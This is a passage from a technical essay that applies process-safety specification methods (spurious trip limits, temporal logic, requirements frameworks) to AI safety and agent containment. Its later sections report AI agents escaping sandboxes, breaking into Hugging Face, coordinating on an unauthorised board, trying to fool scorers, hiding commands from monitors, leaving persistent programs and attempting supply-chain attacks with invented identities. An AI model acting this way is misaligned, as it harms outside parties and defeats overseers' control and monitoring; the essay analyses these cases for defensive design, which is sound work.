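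Two days later, on 21 January, another reaction ran away. The operators again did not depressure, and a pipe burst about seven minutes after the temperature began to climb. The explosion killed one worker and injured 46.

According to EPA, the fires and the vapour cloud "could have contributed" to the operators' reluctance. This caution is appropriate because the operators also had confusing information. The data logger showed zero for temperatures above 760 °C, and some readings appeared only on a panel beneath the reactor, where the worker who went to check them died. The two depressurings of 1992 were not clearly spurious, since one followed a compressor failure and the other a real rise in temperature. The case is therefore evidence that people hesitate to use a protective action that does damage, even when the danger is real.

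Abhari and Tomlinson conclude that depressuring should be automatic. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) agrees, because the temperature in a runaway can rise by 50 °C a minute or more. An automatic function acts without delay, but a bad reading can also make it vent a reactor that is running normally. With the thermometers in the earlier example, a one-out-of-three vote would cause such a trip about once in 19 years, and a two-out-of-three vote about once in 570 years. The spurious trip limit gives the designers a reason to choose the two-out-of-three vote.

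### Where to set the limit

Lundteigen and Rausand note that IEC 61511 requires designers to estimate and consider the spurious trip rate but does not specify how. The standard's limit applies to each function, but in the Kenexis podcast, Marszal argues for a limit on each final element or on the whole plant, because several functions may operate the same valve.

Suppose eight functions can open one depressuring valve. Each function's sensors and logic cause 0.015 false trips a year, and the valve opens by itself 0.035 times a year. Each function then has a rate of 0.05, or one false trip in 20 years, which may look acceptable when each function is specified separately. But the valve opens falsely 8 × 0.015 + 0.035 = 0.155 times a year, about once in six and a half years. Adding the eight function rates would give 0.4, which is too high because it counts the valve's own failures eight times.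 Marszal is right that the limit has to apply to the valve when a false opening is dangerous.

He also considers "infinity" a valid limit for a batch plant that can restart within five minutes, since calculating a rate that nobody cares about wastes effort. That is reasonable if a trip does no damage and a restart adds no risk. The specification should record those reasons, because a later process change could make them untrue. For other plants, he considers one false trip in five or ten years a reasonable general limit.

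The cost of false trips can justify a stricter limit. Replacing a single thermometer with a two-out-of-three arrangement prevents about 0.016 false trips a year. If each trip loses a batch at a cost of €50,000, the change saves around €800 a year, probably less than it costs to maintain two more thermometers. If each trip costs €2 million, as a long shutdown of a large unit might, the change saves about €32,000 a year.

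The consultancy Risknowlogy introduced graded levels for this purpose, which it describes in *The Spurious Trip Level™ Concept For Safety Functions*. The more a false trip costs, the higher the spurious trip level (STL) and the less often the function may trip. Its *Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL* gives an example of how a company might assign the levels. The first four are as follows, with the probabilities for low demand mode.

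| Level | Cost of one false trip | Probability of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| STL 1 | €100,000 to €500,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| STL 2 | €500,000 to €1 million | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| STL 3 | €1 million to €5 million | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| STL 4 | €5 million to €10 million | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

There is no highest level, and each company sets its own cost bands. IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 do not use these levels. The levels give managers a simple way to link money to reliability, but the probability needs a clearer definition. The reactor's single thermometer has about a 0.017 chance of causing a false trip within a year, which is STL 1. With an 8-hour repair, it is falsely tripped only 0.0016% of the time, which would be STL 4. A plain rate, such as one trip in ten years, avoids this ambiguity.

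Only one function opens the reactor's valve, so a limit on the function is also a limit on the valve. The specification could allow one spurious opening in ten years (0.1 a year), including those caused by loss of air or power. The components alone meet this limit at 0.041 a year, but air supply failures raise the total to 0.14. A reserve air tank that kept the valve shut through nine out of ten supply failures would reduce the total to about 0.05.

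## Writing the fields as a formal property

Suppose that, under the reactor's specification, the valve must open within 10 seconds of a reading of 150 °C, may fail to do so on at most 0.5% of demands, and may open without a demand at most once in ten years. A formal property states such requirements in mathematical language so that a computer can check whether a model of the system satisfies them.

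### The function in temporal logic

Temporal logic is ordinary logic with added operators for time. The reactor needs four of them:

- G: at every moment from now on
- F≤10: at some moment within the next 10 seconds
- O≤10: at some moment within the last 10 seconds
- A W B: A stays true until B happens, or for ever if B never happens

In the formulas below, the arrow means "if … then", "open" means the injection valve is fully open, and "opening" is the moment the valve leaves its closed position.

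| Name | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Response | G (reading ≥ 150 → F≤10 open) | Whenever the reading is 150 °C or more, the valve is open within 10 seconds |
| Latching | G (open → (open W reset)) | Once open, the valve stays open until someone resets it |
| No false trips | G (opening → O≤10 (reading ≥ 150)) | The valve opens only if the reading has just been 150 °C or more |

The time limit makes the response formula testable. Without it, the valve would only have to open eventually, and no test could show that the valve had failed, because it might still open after the test ended.

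Formulas also expose gaps that are easy to miss in a sentence. Suppose the reset button sticks while the vessel is still hot. The latching formula then lets the valve close at once, and the response formula requires only that it open again within 10 seconds. A valve that opened for an instant every 10 seconds would satisfy both formulas, but the reactor would probably rupture. Replacing "reset" with "reset and reading < 150" closes this gap. The no-false-trips formula also treats an operator's emergency shutdown and a technician's proof test as violations, so engineers have to add both to the permitted causes.

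### Probability as a separate layer

For any particular stretch of operation, each formula is either true or false. No real equipment can make them true every time, because valves seize and air supplies fail. Engineers therefore add a second layer that limits how often a formula may be false. For the response formula, the limit is:

probability that the valve is open within 10 seconds of a demand ≥ 0.995

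Some logics include such limits. In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), an engineer can write "whenever the reading reaches 150 °C, the probability of F≤10 open is at least 0.995". If this has to hold at every moment, it is stricter than the target in the specification, which is an average. With half-yearly tests, the reactor's single chain has an average failure probability of 0.0033, but the probability passes 0.005 after 3,333 hours, so the chain would violate the PCTL version for the last six weeks before each test. The formal version has to apply the limit to the average over time.

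The limit on false trips, 0.1 openings a year, is also an average. The no-false-trips formula cannot replace it, for two reasons. The reactor's spring opens the valve whenever the compressed air fails, so the real equipment will sometimes violate the formula. The formula also permits some false trips, such as when a faulty thermometer jumps to 160 °C and the valve opens. Engineers can prove the formula for the logic solver's program and use the yearly limit for the equipment as a whole.

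### Requirement, domain knowledge and machine specification

The response formula does not mention the vessel, so a function with the wrong trip point of 185 °C could satisfy its own version of the formula perfectly. To connect the equipment to the hazard, engineers can use a framework that the computer scientist Zave and her colleague Michael Jackson set out in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). It separates three kinds of statement, which for the reactor are:

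- Requirement: the vessel never reaches 180 °C.
- Domain knowledge: after the pump fails, the temperature rises by 3 °C a minute. The thermometer lags by a minute and may read 2 °C low. The agent takes two minutes to halt the rise.
- Machine specification: when the reading reaches 150 °C, the valve opens within 10 seconds.

The design is adequate if the requirement follows logically from the other two:

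domain knowledge + machine specification ⟹ requirement

The machine specification may refer only to things the machine can sense or control. Basu's course notes on an earlier paper by Jackson and Zave describe how to derive it by starting from the requirement and removing everything the machine cannot access. The paper's example is a zoo turnstile. Nobody should enter without paying, but the turnstile can detect only coins and pushes on its barrier. Similarly, the reactor's equipment has access to a thermometer reading, not the true temperature of the vessel.

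The trip point and response time are therefore derived from the requirement and the domain knowledge, which together give the inequality from the section on trip points, T < 169 − 3r, where T is the trip point in °C and r is the response time in minutes. Many pairs satisfy it, including 150 °C with 10 seconds. A trip point of 185 °C violates it for any response time, so the requirement cannot be proved. The reliability calculation cannot reveal this error.

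The proof can succeed even if a statement in the domain knowledge is false. If the vessel actually ruptured at 155 °C, or if the temperature rise accelerated as in the earlier example, a computer would still accept the proof because the requirement follows from the stated assumptions, but the reactor would rupture. Contradictory assumptions are worse, since any conclusion follows from them.

The basic terms also need an explanation outside the logic. Zave and Jackson call this a designation. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course glossary based on their paper, defines a designation as an informal description of what a formal term means. For example, "open" might mean that the valve has finished moving or that the agent is flowing into the vessel. If the agent tank is empty, only the first can be true. Engineers have to choose the meaning in plain language, and their choice determines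 whether the proof has anything to do with ruptures.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same kind of argument for AI systems, in a family of approaches with three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI system affects its environment. A verifier checks the system against the specification, using the world model, and produces a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

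| On the reactor | Zave and Jackson | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|
| The vessel does not rupture | Requirement | Safety specification |
| How the reactor heats and how the agent works | Domain knowledge | World model |
| The valve opens within 10 seconds of a reading of 150 °C | Machine specification | Behaviour of the AI system |
| Derivation of the trip point and response time | Proof | Work of the verifier |
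| At most 0.005 failures per demand | No equivalent | Quantitative guarantee |

The word "specification" can mislead here. Zave and Jackson use it for a description of the machine, but a safety specification in guaranteed-safe AI usually describes outcomes in the world, which Zave and Jackson would call a requirement.

Dalrymple and colleagues explain that the world model is necessary because, without one, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. For the reactor, that check could show that the logic solver sends the trip command at 150 °C, but showing that the vessel survives also requires a model of the vessel.

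"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models range from level 0, where the assumptions stay implicit in the training data, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. A model of the reactor's heating that experts had fully checked would be about level 3. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, and only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. Ordinary testing is level 1 or 2.

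The guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. In a simple example from the paper, the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If the verifier proves that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, then in reality:

probability of satisfying the specification ≥ (1 − ε)^n

Suppose the reactor's model had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in each minute. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a perfect proof would guarantee only a 59% chance of a year without a violation. The true chance could be much higher, because most errors in the model would not rupture the vessel. The formula still gives the accuracy a model needs to support a guarantee over a long period, but someone has to find evidence for ε.

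### Where each field belongs

The fields of the specification can now be sorted by the part they would play in a formal argument.

| Field | Role | On the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Property | The vessel never reaches 180 °C |
| Safe state and how long it lasts | Property | The reaction has stopped and does not restart |
| Reset and manual shutdown | Property | The latching formula and the permitted causes of a trip |
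| Demand and its rate | Assumption | The pump fails once in ten years |
| Behaviour of the process | Assumption | The temperature rises by 3 °C a minute |
| Failure rates and environmental limits | Assumption | The chain fails dangerously once in 76 years |
| Trip point | Derived | 150 °C |
| Response time | Derived | 10 seconds |
| Target failure probability | Property, with a derived value | 0.005 |
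| Maximum spurious trip rate | Property, with a chosen value | 0.1 a year |
| Proof tests | Interval assumed, work outside the logic | Every six months |
| Bypasses | Outside the logic | A technician disconnects the thermometer |
| Rules for each integrity level | Outside the logic | Reviews, checklists and staff competence |

The target failure probability limits how often the response formula may be false. Its value depends on the rupture frequency the owner chooses to tolerate. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally set such risk criteria through collective deliberation.

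The calculation of 0.0033 assumes a thorough proof test every six months, but the formal argument cannot ensure that a technician carries it out. Engineers could also model a bypass as a mode that lasts at most eight hours. If a technician forgets to reconnect the thermometer within that time, the plant no longer matches the model, and the formal proof stops applying without anyone noticing.

Monitoring can reveal some of these mismatches. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, monitors check during the journey whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and the car takes a backup action if they do not. Process plants make a similar but slower check when they compare the actual demand rate with the assumed one.

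### The system that is always stopped

Suppose the reactor's injection valve is open from installation and nobody can close it. The response formula is true because the valve is always open, and the latching formula is true because it never closes. The agent stops every reaction before it starts, so the vessel cannot rupture and the probability of failure on demand is zero. This reactor is useless, but it does better than a working one on every measure except false trips.

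The limit on false trips is supposed to exclude a valve that is always open, but the formula above does not, because it applies only at the moment the valve opens. A limit on the number of false openings would fail for the same reason. Engineers need to require that the valve be closed at the start of each batch and that it close within, say, a minute of a valid reset. Without the second requirement, the valve could open correctly on the first real demand and then stay open for ever, because the latching formula permits a reset to close the valve but does not require it.

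A plant that never starts a batch still satisfies the property. Process safety standards can ignore this case because the owner wants the product and the ordinary control system makes it. The designer of an AI system may need to write the useful task into the property. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) uses the example of a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. A robot that never moves can satisfy "always avoid collisions", at least if nothing runs into it. The full property is "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions", which a stationary robot violates.

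Comparing a system with inaction does not solve the problem, because a system that does nothing matches the baseline exactly and always passes. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. This is a sensible way to avoid blaming an AI system for harm that would have happened anyway.

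### Formal verification of safety controllers

Engineers already prove formal properties of real safety systems, mainly of the program in the logic solver. The particle physics laboratory CERN uses programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and switch equipment in a repeating cycle. It built PLCverif to model-check their programs. CERN first released the tool internally in 2019 and made it open source in September 2020 (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, *PLCverif*, 2022).

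*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of formal verification on a program for GSI, a German accelerator laboratory. The program controls access to a new accelerator facility and keeps people out of areas exposed to particle beams and radiation. It has too many possible configurations to test them all. GSI engineers wrote the requirements, one team at CERN wrote the program, and another CERN team verified it. The teams corrected both the program and the requirements until they matched.

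Part of the program consisted of ready-made Siemens blocks whose code the company keeps secret. One block compares a device's command with its feedback signal. In simplified form, if the two disagree for longer than a set time, an error signal turns on and stays on until someone acknowledges it. This rule has the same structure as the reactor's response and latching formulas.

A model checker needs the code, so the verification team wrote a substitute for the block. They ran the original in a simulator, recorded its outputs cycle by cycle, and used PLCverif to confirm that the substitute gave the same outputs. The simplified version needed six cycles, while the full version needed six tables of 25 cycles each and about 100 lines of code. The team confirmed the match only for the scenarios they simulated, so a proof about the whole program assumes that the real block has no other behaviour.

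The faults they describe come from several CERN projects and fall into three groups: incomplete requirements (the most common), errors in the program and minor mistakes in documents. In one example, one signal turns an output on and another turns it off, but the requirements do not specify what happens when both arrive together. The result then depends on which instruction the programmer put last. On the reactor, the equivalent would be a trip and a reset in the same cycle. In another example, a system in manual mode could receive requests for automatic and forced mode at once, and nobody had specified which should take priority.

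An unstated assumption could also cause false alarms. If one module always sends the value "false" to the next, a check of the second module alone may report a failure that occurs only when the value is "true". The engineers can add the assumption to the requirement or make the second module safe for both values.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues give no counts, and they explain that in the most common group the program usually did what the engineers wanted and the written requirement was wrong. The list therefore shows that formal work finds gaps in specifications, which fits the HSE study's finding that specification was the largest group of causes. It does not show how many of the gaps were dangerous. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which presents a rival tool, credits PLCverif with finding hidden safety violations in a CERN accelerator's protection system that manual review had missed. A competitor has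 little reason to exaggerate this, but the paper gives no details of the violations.

According to the same work, PLCverif's main method gives only bounded proofs, which cover a fixed number of cycles, and its unbounded method struggles with programs that contain timers or counters. The bound must be at least the timer's length divided by the cycle time, plus one. With a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the reactor's 10-second response needs 101 cycles, which seems manageable. A timer for the six hours during which the agent works would need about 216,000 cycles.

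None of this verifies the physical part of the chain. The check of the Siemens block used a fixed cycle time because only the number of cycles mattered. Such a proof could show that the reactor's logic solver sends its command on time, but not that the valve then moves or that a trip point of 150 °C is low enough to protect the vessel.

### The objection that no adequate world model exists

For the reactor, engineers need to model one vessel, one thermometer and one chemical agent. An AI system that deals with the public or designs new molecules may need a model of people or of biology. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody has such a model. He writes that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with the rules, a prover would rarely have accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive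 strong guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, notes that the function of much human RNA is unknown, and compares what some proposals would need to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the discussion of Dickson's post that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience and that each branch of engineering has reliable models built on it. His main point is that engineers can design systems to be provably safe, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. This also weakens a more theoretical objection from Young, whose *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports a proof that even simplified forms of self-verification belong to a class of problems with no known efficient general method. A designer can avoid the hard cases by keeping the system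 simple, as the reactor's designers did when they made the logic solver compare one number with another.

This works for the system but not for its surroundings. Another participant in the discussion accepts that a program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors against each other. Proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in some database server on the internet is harder, because the proof would need a description of every server the program might reach. Omohundro then described the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and AI hardware, and having trusted systems check designs that come with proofs from an untrusted AI. That is more plausible, but a further reply pointed out that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure.

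Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible.

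The point about explicit assumptions is the strongest, because an engineer can challenge a figure like "3 °C a minute" when a plant writes it in its specification. The argument from dangerous plans is weaker, because a verifier needs a model that covers every harmful effect of every permitted action, while a dangerous system only needs one good enough for a single plan to succeed. The system's own model may also be unreadable to the people who have to trust it.

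For unpredictable behaviour, such as that of humans, the paper proposes a model that allows a whole set of possible behaviours and a proof that holds for all of them. In the reactor example, engineers could assume only that the temperature never rises faster than 12 °C a minute, instead of assuming a rise of exactly 3 °C a minute. The proof would then cover every slower rise, including a curve that accelerated up to that limit. But a limit of 12 °C a minute leaves barely any room for a trip point above the normal range, and a limit of 13 °C leaves none. In that case, the reactor could be proved safe only if it never ran. In an open environment, the set of possible behaviours may be so wide that only inaction is provably safe.

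Delgrange, who favours formal methods, agrees that the assumptions behind current techniques "collapse" in open-ended settings. He suggests that an AI system should learn its world model and continually measure how far to trust it. If the warehouse robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used, the verifier should mark the route as uncertified, because forklifts might cross it. This is a research agenda, and a working method would need a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar situations.

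### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas in Britain is a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Under its first director, Dalrymple, the programme's aims were to use advanced AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

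The programme has since changed course twice. ARIA cancelled the next phase of its machine-learning work shortly before applications closed, explaining in November 2025 that it expected ordinary AI progress to deliver many of the same capabilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). According to Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, £18 million went instead to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Her revised plan of May 2026 also treats timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before.

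The second change is in applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency dropped a planned call for projects that combine software with physical systems and is concentrating on cybersecurity. It is funding eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include AI agent containment and the code on Android devices. The earlier projects on physical systems, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to their scheduled end.

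ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to any difficulty in modelling the physical world, so they are not evidence for Dickson's objection. But because of them, most of the new application money will test formal methods where world models are easiest to write. Ammann cites an American military research project in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter, but those proofs covered software, not how the helicopter flies. Even if proofs became easier to produce, people would still need to check the assumptions. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving, and the programme is funding tools to help people examine them.

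## Hazard, demand and safe state for an AI system

For an AI system, someone must first choose which accident to prevent, whereas the reactor's designers already knew. Suppose a developer tests an agent, a language model that carries out a task on its own by running commands and reading the results. The task is to break into a simulated company network and retrieve a hidden file. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and is allowed to contact only the simulated network and a server that supplies software packages. The developer runs this test 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year. The hazardous event is an unauthorised action on a system outside the test environment, such as logging in to another company's server.

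### Why "loss of control" is too vague

Writers on AI risk often call the danger "loss of control". An engineer could not fill in a specification from that phrase, though it may be a good name for the general worry.

| What the specification needs | "Loss of control" | "Unauthorised action on an outside system" |
|---|---|---|
| The moment the event occurs | No agreed moment | The action takes effect on the outside system |
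| Something to measure | Nothing specific | Connections, logins and changes beyond the permitted network |
| A state that avoids the event | Unclear | Nothing the agent controls can act outside |
| A demand rate | Nothing to count | Attempts per run |

The narrower event excludes much of what people mean by loss of control. An agent that falsified its own test results would not access an outside system, so that hazard would need a separate safety function, as high pressure does on the reactor.

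"Outside" and "unauthorised" also need definitions. The developer's other computers should count as outside, because an agent that takes them over has left the test environment. Authorisation is harder to define. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave some agents internet access so that they could download tools. According to OpenAI, which supplied one of the models, AISI meant to authorise attacks only on a simulated network, and its instructions named several systems as out of scope. The instructions did not explicitly say how the agents could use the internet, so an agent that opened an account on a public website arguably broke no written rule.

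A model may also come to think during a run that it has been given permission. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a later AISI simulation in which the model often asked for permission before attacking. A scripted response left the decision to the model, which in some runs treated that as consent, even when its reasoning had noted that probably no person had written the response. The example's specification could authorise only package downloads and actions inside the simulated network, and require a named person to approve anything else.

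### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident similar to the invented example happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had no direct internet access and ran without the safeguards of its released products. But from 8 July, they reached the public internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private code and data. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

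METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. These counts are approximate. The three investigators had six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

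OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the answers to their tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. In both accounts, the agents attacked another company to pass a test, and no person had asked them to attack it.

### An agent creates its own demands

The terms from the reactor carry over to the example agent.

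| Term | Reactor | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A reaction that can run away | A model that can break into computers |
| Initiating event | The coolant pump stops | The agent finds no permitted way to finish its task |
| Demand | The temperature is too high | The agent attempts an unauthorised action outside |
| Hazardous event | The vessel ruptures | The action takes effect |

A coolant pump fails for reasons unrelated to the injection valve, but an AI agent's demands on the protection around it can depend on that protection. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that relied on files stored online. The sandbox blocked the files, which made the task impossible, so the agent tried to break through the sandbox.

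Impossible tasks also mattered in July. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task came up there about 47 times as often as a solved one. If demands followed the same pattern, removing the unsolved tasks would prevent 93% of them. Checking that each task has a permitted solution is therefore a low-effort way to reduce the demand rate, like cleaning the fuel filter in the earlier heater example. It would not be enough by itself, because some agents in AISI's July test went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

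Demands from different agents are not independent either. After a few of OpenAI's agents found the message board, others joined and shared what they had learned. In AISI's test, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. An analyst who treated these runs as independent would underestimate the chance of many demands at once, as with the three reactors that lose the same cooling water.

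The agent may also interfere with its monitoring. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both can be true if they concern different records or runs. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. The agent could thus both create the demand and disable the function, as the shared thermometer did on the reactor.

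Demands also occurred before July. Agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, and a security alert on 27 June led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they decided they did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. A single escape was enough to disprove the assumption that the sandbox was sealed.

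### What the measured rates mean

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs from a July test in which seven models had real internet access. In 10 runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

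The 8% is an average over very different models. Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Mythos 5 must account for nine of the ten runs. Most of the actions also belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so the sample is less informative than ten separate cases would be.

AISI's later test used a simulated internet and counted completed supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that others will install. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's own comparison of two of the models ranked them in the opposite order.

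| Test | Event counted | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, real internet | Any unsanctioned action | Mythos 5 | 21% (9 of 43) |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% (1 of 35) |
| | | Five other models | 0% (0 of 44) |
| AISI, simulated internet | Completed supply-chain attack | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | Going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
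| | | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

Socket is a security company that sells protection against such attacks, but it is quoting figures that OpenAI published to promote its new model. OpenAI also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These results can both be true, because a model can stay within its limits on ordinary work and still exceed them more often when a difficult security task leads it towards other people's software. Anyone quoting a demand rate therefore has to state the model, the task and the event, and Sol's rate of 3%, 6.3% or 48% means little without them.

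Several test conditions raise the rate. AISI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, and the agent had no instruction to avoid deceiving people. Longer runs matter too, since OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the message board as they did more reasoning. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that its production instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

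Simulation could raise or lower the rate. A model that recognises a simulation may behave better because it expects to be checked, or worse because nobody can get hurt. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers this the main limitation of its supply-chain test. The agent had real internet access in July, but even then AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real.

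A developer who wants a demand rate for the example should measure it with the same instructions, filters and tools as the real runs. Permissive tests are still useful for estimating what would happen if those filters failed.

At 20 runs a day, AISI's average of 8% would mean about 600 demands a year, or one every 15 hours. A rate a hundred times lower would still mean about six a year. Low demand mode allows at most one a year, or one in 7,300 runs. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 22,000 runs without a demand, which would take three years at the same pace. The 44 clean runs by the five other models are compatible with a true rate of up to 6.6%.

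The agent's function therefore operates in high demand mode, unlike almost every function in a process plant. If it broke without anyone noticing, the next demand would probably arrive before the next test, even if tests were weekly. The demand rate can also change with each new model. In AISI's simulated test, it rose from 6.3% to 29.2% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. This result measures ability rather than willingness to break rules, but it suggests more of the attempts would succeed.

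### Five ways to stop an agent

When a demand comes, the function could do any of five things.

| Action | What it stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Block one action | That attempt | An agent looking for another way |
| Suspend the agent | Its next steps | Copies, programs it started, valid passwords |
| Revoke its credentials | Access that depends on them | Credentials it created or found elsewhere |
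| Roll back its changes | Effects on the developer's own systems | Copied data, messages already sent |
| Pause every agent or the training run | All further work by the developer's agents | Anything left on outside systems |

The standard requires a safe state to be stable, but OpenAI's report shows that some of these states can be short-lived. On 9 July, the company's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent then found a way around them. Blocking is the least disruptive response, but it leaves the source of the demand running.

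Revoking credentials did not work for long either. On 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, agents got onto the internet again through a flaw OpenAI did not know about.

Suspending an agent stops only that agent. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. The earlier agents had also installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that kept checking for new commands. Programs like this can keep running after the agent that wrote them has stopped. Many computing platforms restart a stopped process automatically, so the function has to cancel the restart as well.

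Copies of a model are easy to miss. OpenAI reported that all work with the model family behind most of the attack had stopped by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version. A developer who specifies "all copies stopped" as the safe state needs a reliable list of where the copies are.

By Marszal's test of minimum and sufficient actions, the example's function should suspend the agent and every program it started, revoke every credential it held or created, and remove anything that another agent could use. The function need not delete the agent's notes from its own sandbox unless other agents could read them. It should suspend the agent before revoking the credentials, because an agent that was still running might look for others. In July, agents found working credentials that strangers had accidentally published.

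The safe state in the example could be specified as: "No program the agent started is running, no credential it held or created works, and no other agent can reach anything it left behind." The specification also needs a reset condition, for example that a named person has established how the agent got out and checked the repair. On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its tests before the people in charge of incident response understood why the message board mattered.

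Part of this state may be outside the developer's control. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents' accounts and code were still on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove them and to notify the people the agent had contacted. Nobody can roll back a message that someone has already read, so the specification has to define what counts as "sufficiently mitigated" for such effects.

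### Which deployments have a passive safe state

Whether stopping an agent leads to a passive safe state depends on what the agent was doing.

| Deployment | After a sudden stop | Passive safe state? |
|---|---|---|
| Test in a sandbox with no route out | Nothing can act and nobody needs the result | Yes |
| Test with internet access | Accounts, messages or code may remain outside | Only after the clean-up |
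| Programming assistant whose changes wait for review | An unfinished draft remains | Yes |
| Agent that moves records between two databases | Some records may be missing or duplicated | Only if it can undo or complete the move |
| Agent that controls a plant's cooling | The cooling may stop | No, unless another controller takes over |

The function is for cases in which the example agent has escaped its sandbox, so the second row applies. If the sandbox works, the agent belongs in the first row.

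The specification needs a rule for half-finished work in each kind of task. Database programmers often group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so an agent that stops partway through leaves the records as they were. Sending an email or paying a supplier cannot work this way, so the specification might require the agent to get approval before such a step.

When people depend on the service, the safe state has to include whatever replaces the agent. A hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations could go back to human schedulers, but only while enough of them still know the job. The specification would need to include the number of schedulers and the time they need to take over, just as it would include the fuel supply for a backup pump.

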